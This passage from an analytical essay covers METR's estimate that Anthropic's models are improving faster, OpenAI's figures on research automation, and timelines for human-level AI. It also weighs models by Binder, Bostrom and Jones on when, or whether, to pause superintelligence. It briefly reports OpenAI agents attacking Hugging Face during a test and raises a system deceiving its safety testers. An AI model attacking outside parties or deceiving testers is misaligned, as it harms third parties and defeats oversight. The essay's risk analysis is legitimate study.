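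The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence range of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. The difference may be due to Anthropic catching up with other developers, which would make its acceleration a poor guide to the whole field. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

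METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used for training. But it could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. Outsiders cannot check the 80 percent figure, and even METR considers it very uncertain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions but defended the removals, arguing that publishing the causes would show other developers how to go faster.

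Anthropic staff gave a much higher estimate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls, those using the best internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. Even if their estimates were correct, the company would not necessarily progress twelve times as fast, because AI may speed up parts of a project that were not holding it back.

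In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Results on real research

OpenAI publishes figures on the work its researchers give to AI. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often AI agents complete tasks by themselves. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore still need a great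 deal of human direction on tasks that take most of a working day. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam argues that these figures discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. Allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, he calculates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on OpenAI tasks of about 16 minutes and Google tasks of about nine minutes. Extrapolating from the capabilities index gives horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He also finds that the 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

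He is right about the gap, which is larger than the factor of up to ten that might come from timing people who are new to a task. How much it affects the arrival date depends on how fast AI is improving at real work. Even a hundredfold gap closes in a little over two years if horizons on real work double every four months, but it takes more than 13 years if they double every two years.

OpenAI's figures also include evidence against slow growth. In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had on tasks half as long in March. The task length at which they succeeded about a quarter of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks without much reducing the occasional failures that hold down the 80 percent horizon. Both figures could also reflect changes in which tasks researchers give them.

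AI agents can complete the tasks in a research project without producing good research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general limit, but they fit METR's finding that models are much weaker when a task requires judgement.

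### Whether the speedup feeds itself

AI could double the pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion, because the pace might not keep rising after that. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the Anthropic investigation strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI reaches superintelligence.

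He divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI must supply more research labour, more labour must increase total research effort, and more effort must produce better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models brought a large increase in useful labour. The evidence for the other two is weaker. A doubling of speed without faster growth in computing power is evidence that chips do not yet limit the pace, but they could later.

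METR saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about obstacles several times during the investigation. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast. If human-level AI would take another ten years at the old pace, it would take five at double the pace. It would take nearly eight years at METR's lower figure of 1.3 times the old pace, and a little over three at its upper figure of 3.

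### What forecasters expect

The Anthropic investigation caused some forecasters to bring their dates forward. Daniel Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as saying that the intelligence explosion will apparently happen in 2027 after all. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Most people who worry about such risks still expect them to be a few years away.

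Other forecasts are much later, but they are often about different events.

| Forecaster | Event | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April to May 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

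Metaculus's earlier question requires one system that can pass a set of tests, including a conversation test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Its later question adds harder tests, one of which requires a robot to assemble a model car. A system could meet the first definition and still be unable to do research. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out physical work but requires high performance in every other occupation, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay the date for years. None of the definitions in the last three rows includes superintelligence.

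The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that this kind of AI will exist before 2100, and the panel's median chance of that was 80 percent. This implies roughly a 40 percent chance by 2050, half of the 80 percent, so the date by which such AI is more likely than not is later. The institute's superforecasters gave 2047 under the same condition. Both groups answered several months before METR's investigation of Anthropic, so their forecasts do not take it into account.

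### What the forecasts imply for the race

Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI imply a hazard of about 0.07 percent a year. The table applies that rate to three possible waits. The shortest ends near Metaculus's date for general AI, the middle one near the expert panel's median, and the longest just after 2100. The last column gives the break-even hazard for each wait.

| Wait for human-level AI | Chance that a catastrophe comes first at 0.07% a year | Break-even hazard per year |
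|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.35% | 13.9% |
| 25 years | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| 75 years | 5.1% | 0.92% |

Forecasters whose dates for AI differ by decades therefore still agree that it is likely to come before a catastrophe, unless they think the danger is far greater than Ord does. Even Martin Rees's pessimistic estimate, about 0.71 percent a year, is below the break-even hazard for a 75-year wait. Prinz's suggestion that people may destroy themselves first is now plausible only if the world is far more dangerous than these estimates imply, or if there is reason to think the measurements are badly misleading about how close AI is.

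If the three waits are equally likely, the chance of a catastrophe coming first is about 2.4 percent, and the 75-year wait accounts for about seven-tenths of that risk. Moving the earliest forecasts from 2032 to 2027 makes very little difference. These figures assume a constant hazard and leave out the danger from superintelligence itself.

### What could slow the pace

Part of the recent acceleration may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, predicts that progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies can't keep expanding reinforcement learning, the method of rewarding successful attempts, as quickly as they have. A company that uses 1 percent of its computing power for this can increase it tenfold, and then tenfold again, without buying new chips. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the company's total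 computing power. The argument is sound, but METR found no slowdown at Anthropic up to October. Help from AI may have made up for the smaller gains from reinforcement learning, or the company may not have reached the limit yet.

The total supply is also limited. Chip factories take years to build, and the largest data centres need about as much electricity as a nuclear reactor produces. Power stations and transmission lines can take longer to build than the data centres they serve. For several years, companies could grow faster than the chip industry by spending more and buying chips that would otherwise have gone into other products. They can't do this forever, because a budget that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in a decade.

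Developers can also decide to pause their work. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI halted some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models and said it would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

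Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on 12 September for the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, disagreed. Anthropic kept improving its own models. METR's investigation covered the weeks before and after his appeal. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October.

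Pauses this short hardly change the arrival date. If time horizons double every four months, a two-week pause by every developer would make those horizons about 8 percent shorter than they would otherwise have been, and a one-year pause would make them an eighth as long. Cancelling a public release may not slow research at all, because a company can keep using the model internally, and Anthropic's fastest progress came from models it had not released.

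A longer pause would need governments to enforce it or competitors to trust one another. Chalmers thought decisions of this kind were the most likely reason a singularity would not happen. A trend in time horizons doesn't show whether people will make such a decision, so someone who forecasts human-level AI for 2027 or 2032 is also predicting that they won't.

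## 2014 to 2026: from predicting the arrival date to choosing it

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their own training in 2026, so the singularity's arrival date depends partly on what people decide. Chalmers and Prinz asked whether humanity would live to see the singularity, but anyone who can hasten or delay it also has to ask which date would be best. An earlier date leaves less time for another catastrophe to happen first, but also less time to make superintelligence safe. By 2014, Bostrom had supplied the main ideas for weighing these effects, and other writers have since built mathematical models on them.

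### Why a very long delay can be worth it

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify delaying space colonization by more than ten million years. Stars give off energy whether or not anyone uses it, so every year that humanity stays on one planet wastes resources that could support enormous numbers of people. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay wastes only a small part of what is available, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the resources would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years would waste 1 percent of them, which is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing everything.

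This conclusion requires an impersonal view, on which the lives of people who may exist in the future also count. On a person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who already exist, and nearly all of them will be dead in a hundred years. Bostrom acknowledged in the same article that someone who holds the person-affecting view has a stronger reason to care about speed.

Even on the impersonal view, a delay is worthwhile only if humanity survives it. Ord's estimates imply a risk of 0.07 percent a year from dangers other than AI. At that rate, humanity has less than one chance in a thousand of surviving 10,000 years, so nobody could spend ten million years making superintelligence safer without first removing most of the other dangers.

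### When to stop waiting

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity stays in some condition. Nuclear war, for example, is a risk for as long as countries keep nuclear arsenals, and the total risk grows every year. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the one to superintelligence, and its size depends on how well people have prepared. Waiting therefore adds state risk, but it lowers the step risk if people use the time well. Bostrom's argument for having superintelligence before nanotechnology left out this trade-off by treating the step risk as the same in either order.

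Damon Binder turned the trade-off into a simple model in 2021. Let c again be the yearly hazard from other dangers and q the risk from superintelligence, which now depends on the launch date. If people launch after t years, humanity's chance of surviving both is

e^(−ct) × (1 − q).

If c is 1 percent, each extra year of waiting reduces the first factor by about 1 percent. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of a safe launch, 1 − q, rises by a larger percentage. Bostrom (2026) concludes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

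Suppose that safety research reduces q by a constant proportion r each year. The chance of a safe launch then rises by rq a year, which is a proportional increase of rq/(1 − q). Setting this equal to c and solving for q gives the risk at which people should stop waiting:

q = c / (c + r).

The table assumes that q starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current value each year. If people launched immediately, the chance of survival would be 80 percent in every row.

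| Background hazard per year (c) | Launch when q reaches | Length of the wait | Chance of surviving both dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (implied by Ord) | 0.7% | 34 years | 97% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.7% (implied by Rees) | 6.5% | 11 years | 86% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% | 20% | none | 80% |

The acceptable risk depends only on the ratio of c to r. If c is 0.1 percent and safety research reduces q by 1 percent a year, people should launch when q falls to 9 percent. The threshold is the same when both rates are ten times as high, but q reaches it in eight years instead of 79.

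The least supported number in this calculation is r, the rate at which safety research reduces the danger from superintelligence. Researchers have tried to estimate the background hazard, but nobody has measured r, because no superintelligence exists yet. The model also assumes that people can launch one whenever they like and that a safe one would remove every other danger.

A permanent ban is never the best policy in this model, because a constant background hazard eventually makes extinction certain, and even a very dangerous launch is better than certain extinction. This conclusion fails if people can keep reducing the background hazard by other means.

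Binder noticed that countries and individuals can have reason to launch earlier than humanity as a whole should. A government that fears a 5 percent annual chance of its own destruction would use 5 percent as its c. With r at 10 percent, it should launch once q falls to 33 percent, although humanity should wait for a much lower figure. If a new safety technique cut q from 40 to 30 percent, the government would launch a machine that it would otherwise have held back, and the technique would have increased the near-term risk of extinction.

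### Faster growth as protection

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a case for faster economic growth in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2020), which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. He argued that humanity may be in a dangerous period because it is advanced enough to build weapons that could kill everyone but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives, so they become willing to spend more on staying alive. Faster growth would bring that spending sooner.

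Suppose humanity has to become four times as rich to leave the dangerous period, and the risk of catastrophe until then is 0.2 percent a year. At 2 percent annual growth, the period lasts about 69 years and the total risk is 13 percent. At 4 percent, it lasts about 35 years and the total risk is 7 percent. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that slowing growth is a mistake in this situation, even if faster growth makes the next few years more dangerous.

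Their result holds only if the danger depends on the level of technology and not on how fast it changes. In the example, if doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly hazard, the total risk is still 13 percent. If each dangerous invention carries its own step risk, humanity faces the same step risks at any speed, and may be less careful when it hurries. Superintelligence is the clearest example of a step risk, so the argument supports speeding up medicine or general economic growth more than it supports speeding up AI.

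The economist Charles Jones, one of the authors of the study of falling research productivity, considered AI directly in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). He asked how long people should run a machine that makes the economy grow very fast but might kill everyone in any year it is running. Say that it raises growth to g a year, that it carries an extinction risk of k a year, and that people can switch it off after T years and keep what they have gained. Assume also that each doubling of income is worth the same to people, and that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption at the start. The best T is the one that maximises

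e^(−kT) × (6 + gT).

The first factor is the chance that everyone is still alive, and the second is the value of a year of life after incomes have grown. The solution is T = 1/k − 6/g. If growth (g) is 10 percent a year and the risk of extinction (k) is 1 percent a year, people should run the machine for 40 years, which would make them about 55 times as rich and carry a 33 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, T is negative, so they should never switch it on.

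The answer also depends heavily on how much people value becoming richer. If each doubling of income is worth only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years even at a risk of 1 percent a year, for a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones found that people should accept much more risk if the machine also lowers death rates, because someone who is already rich gains little from more money but a great deal from more years of life.

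### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper discusses the prospect of longer lives and adopts the person-affecting view. He compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation, who might die in surgery but will certainly die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

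He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If everyone always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching it increases life expectancy if

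(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, if x is below about 97 percent. The high figure comes from the assumption about ageing. If superintelligence only raised the remaining life expectancy from 40 to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives some of his results for the delay that maximises life expectancy.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
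|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little. Very fast progress also favours an early launch because researchers soon finish most of the work. The longest delays come at intermediate rates of progress, when the initial risk is high.

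The model is almost the same as Binder's. If m₀ is a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence and m₁ the risk after it, the best time to launch is when q falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Apart from the small correction for m₁, this is Binder's formula with each person's own death replacing human extinction. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to an m₀ of 2.5 percent a year, about 36 times the hazard that Ord's estimates imply for existential catastrophes other than AI. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by about 10 percent a year, waiting 34 years maximises humanity's chance of survival, while waiting eight months maximises people's own life expectancy. Most of Bostrom's case for an early launch therefore comes from ordinary deaths, which would not end AI research.

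His figure of 2.5 percent also overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It implies more than 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the population. His figure is too high because he gives everyone the same constant risk of death, but most people alive today will die several decades from now. At 0.75 percent a year, the formula gives a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true answer is a little shorter, because the people now alive get older during the wait.

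The best date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old already has an annual death rate of about 0.07 percent, so the formula gives an acceptable risk of zero. They benefit from waiting as long as safety keeps improving and they stay young. Someone with a 6 percent chance of dying each year should accept a risk of about 36 percent. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have reason to prefer an earlier date, and that a policy that prioritizes the worst off would bring the date forward.

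Bostrom tests several other assumptions, and some of them change the answer a lot. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, the best delay in the basic model is zero. It rises to 29 years if people value each year of life 3 percent less than the year before it. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Adding a moderate aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 4.4 years. Bostrom relies more on the general pattern than on the individual figures, which seems right.

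### When to pause

In the simple models, a year of safety research reduces the risk by the same proportion whenever it happens. Bostrom thinks the research would be most useful just after developers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent but before they deploy it widely. Researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work, whereas earlier they have to guess what it will be like.

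In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the risk falls by 5 percent a year for the five years before such a system exists. Once it exists, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, then at 25 percent for a year, and more slowly after that. A pause of 1.3 years at this stage cuts the risk almost in half, while the same pause earlier would cut it by about 6 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build the system as quickly as possible and then pause for 1.3 years.

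The plan follows from rates he chose, which he has no measurements to support. A system that can deceive its testers might make safety research harder just when he expects it to be easiest. Developers would also have to stop when the system is most valuable and their rivals are close behind. But if he is right about the burst of progress, a pause in 2026 uses up time and political support that would achieve more later.

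He also considers a model in which nobody knows the initial risk and researchers run safety tests after the system exists. The best launch date then depends on the results, so developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This policy helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad results.

Bostrom gives many reasons why a pause could do harm. It might come too early, and people might then refuse to pause again when it matters. Governments might exempt military projects and so move AI development into secret programmes. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, which would make progress more sudden when it ended. A temporary ban could become permanent, or the authority enforcing it could become oppressive. He considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it ends automatically when a competitor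 catches up. But he estimates that any developer's lead is only a few months, which might be too short even for his 1.3 years.

He would accept a longer delay if medicine made waiting less deadly. If people became confident that treatments would cut the risk of death from ageing by 90 percent within five years, most of them could expect to survive a delay of 50 years. But if AI that is not yet superintelligent makes wars or engineered diseases more likely, the delay should be shorter.

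### Objections and replies

Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work in this paper. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, found this striking in a writer whose earlier work had emphasised the enormous number of people who could live in the future. He accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, making the bold claim that humanity should hurry and then retreating, when challenged, to the modest claim that the calculation merely follows from the person-affecting view.

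In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a similar complaint. He pointed out that the conclusions call the comparison with surgery "the appropriate analogy" without stating the condition that only existing people count. He also argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

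Bostrom replied that he considers the person-affecting view one component of a more plausible view, worth studying separately, and does not endorse it overall. He added that governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to counting all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments don't count everyone equally, but said this is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out.

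The difference matters because even modest concern for future people changes the result. Another reader recalculated the case in which the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. Bostrom's best delay of eight months gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. If they give up a tenth of that for future generations, they can wait 11 years and still expect to live about 1,008 years. The longer delay lowers the risk of extinction from about 19 percent to 6 percent. Bostrom's model therefore gives only a weak reason to launch at its preferred date, even for people who care mostly about themselves.

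The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that life expectancy leaves out some of people's preferences, such as wanting their children to be happy or the world not to end. Bostrom answered that although concern for children favours a later date, concern for parents favours an earlier one. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end belongs to the analysis he had set aside. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He cites no survey to support this guess, but Bostrom has no evidence that they would accept it either.

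Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and suggests requiring a solid majority of the world's population instead. The comparison with surgery makes the omission more noticeable, because surgeons need their patients' permission. Bostrom told Kulveit that people can analyse the benefits and risks of a choice without settling who should make it. This is true, but a calculation of average life expectancy gives no reason to impose the risk on people who reject it.

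One reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, killing 97 percent of humanity to give everyone else 1,400 years is about as good as a 97 percent chance that everyone dies. The reader thought nearly everyone would find the first deal horrifying. For anyone who cares about the future, the reader added, the second is worse because it will probably leave no survivors. Bostrom replied that his inequality only shows when life expectancy rises, and does not make a 97 percent risk acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between deliberately killing people and allowing a technology to develop.

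Other readers asked why Bostrom compared superintelligence only with ordinary death. One proposed cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that later doctors can revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, but noted that hardly anyone chooses cryonics and that medical progress has been slow. He did not estimate how likely a breakthrough is without superintelligence, though he wrote in his paper that a breakthrough could delay the best launch date considerably. Another reader pointed out that people might survive a badly controlled superintelligence only to live in permanent servitude. Bostrom's calculation omits this possibility, which lowers the acceptable risk if servitude is worse than death.

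### The case for a long halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the opposite policy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. Developers train a system without designing its goals, and nobody understands these systems well enough to predict what they will pursue once they are far more capable than people. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and on the research that leads to it.

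According to Bostrom, they still seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. They suggest using genetic engineering to create exceptionally intelligent people who could solve the safety problem, which recalls Good's 1962 hope for specially bred geniuses.

Their pessimism about the present risk is compatible with Binder's model. Suppose superintelligence built today would have a 99 percent chance of killing everyone, a better approach would reduce this risk by 5 percent a year, and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year. Humanity should then wait 78 years, which would raise its chance of survival from 1 percent to about 91 percent. If the risk fell by only 1 percent a year, the wait would be 239 years and the chance of survival about 72 percent. Over such long periods, reducing the danger of war and disease becomes nearly as important as making AI safe.

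People can support a halt without being as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they call even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and point out that society takes strict precautions against much smaller risks, for example in the nuclear industry. They propose halting progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which might take decades.

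Whether a 10 percent risk justifies waiting depends on how dangerous it is to wait. Binder's model strongly supports a halt if the background hazard is as low as Ord's estimates imply. At a hazard of 0.07 percent a year, waiting improves humanity's chance of survival as long as it reduces the 10 percent risk by more than about 0.6 percent of its value each year. On Bostrom's assumptions about individual deaths, the risk would have to fall by about 20 percent a year to justify any delay. So the disagreement about a halt is largely about whether the purpose is to save humanity or the people alive now.

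The disagreement is also about whether safety research could continue during a halt. If researchers learn most by studying powerful systems, as Bostrom expects, a ban on building those systems could slow the research needed to end the ban. Scher and colleagues think researchers are so far from solving the problem that they need the time anyway. Their draft would let people keep using existing AI, so safety researchers could still study today's models, but not the more capable ones that worry them most.

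The draft agreement would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, which is less than DeepSeek needed for its R1 model, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research into better training methods, because they would let developers build more capable systems within the limits. The United States and China would lead the coalition and check each other's compliance.

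Binder and Bostrom treat the date as something a single decision-maker can set, but rival countries each control only their own programmes. Tan writes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts people will delay an uncertain project, yet the United States and China are investing faster while acknowledging that the result could be a global catastrophe. Tan explains this as a race to act first. A country that waits may lose its position to a rival, and waiting does not protect it if the rival's system kills everyone.

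The time a pause would gain therefore depends on who takes part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries agreed to stop but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer would probably reach the same point in a couple of years. Both periods are far shorter than the 34-year pause recommended in Binder's model with Ord's hazard and an initial risk of 20 percent. But either might be long enough for much of the work that Bostrom hopes to do in a late pause.
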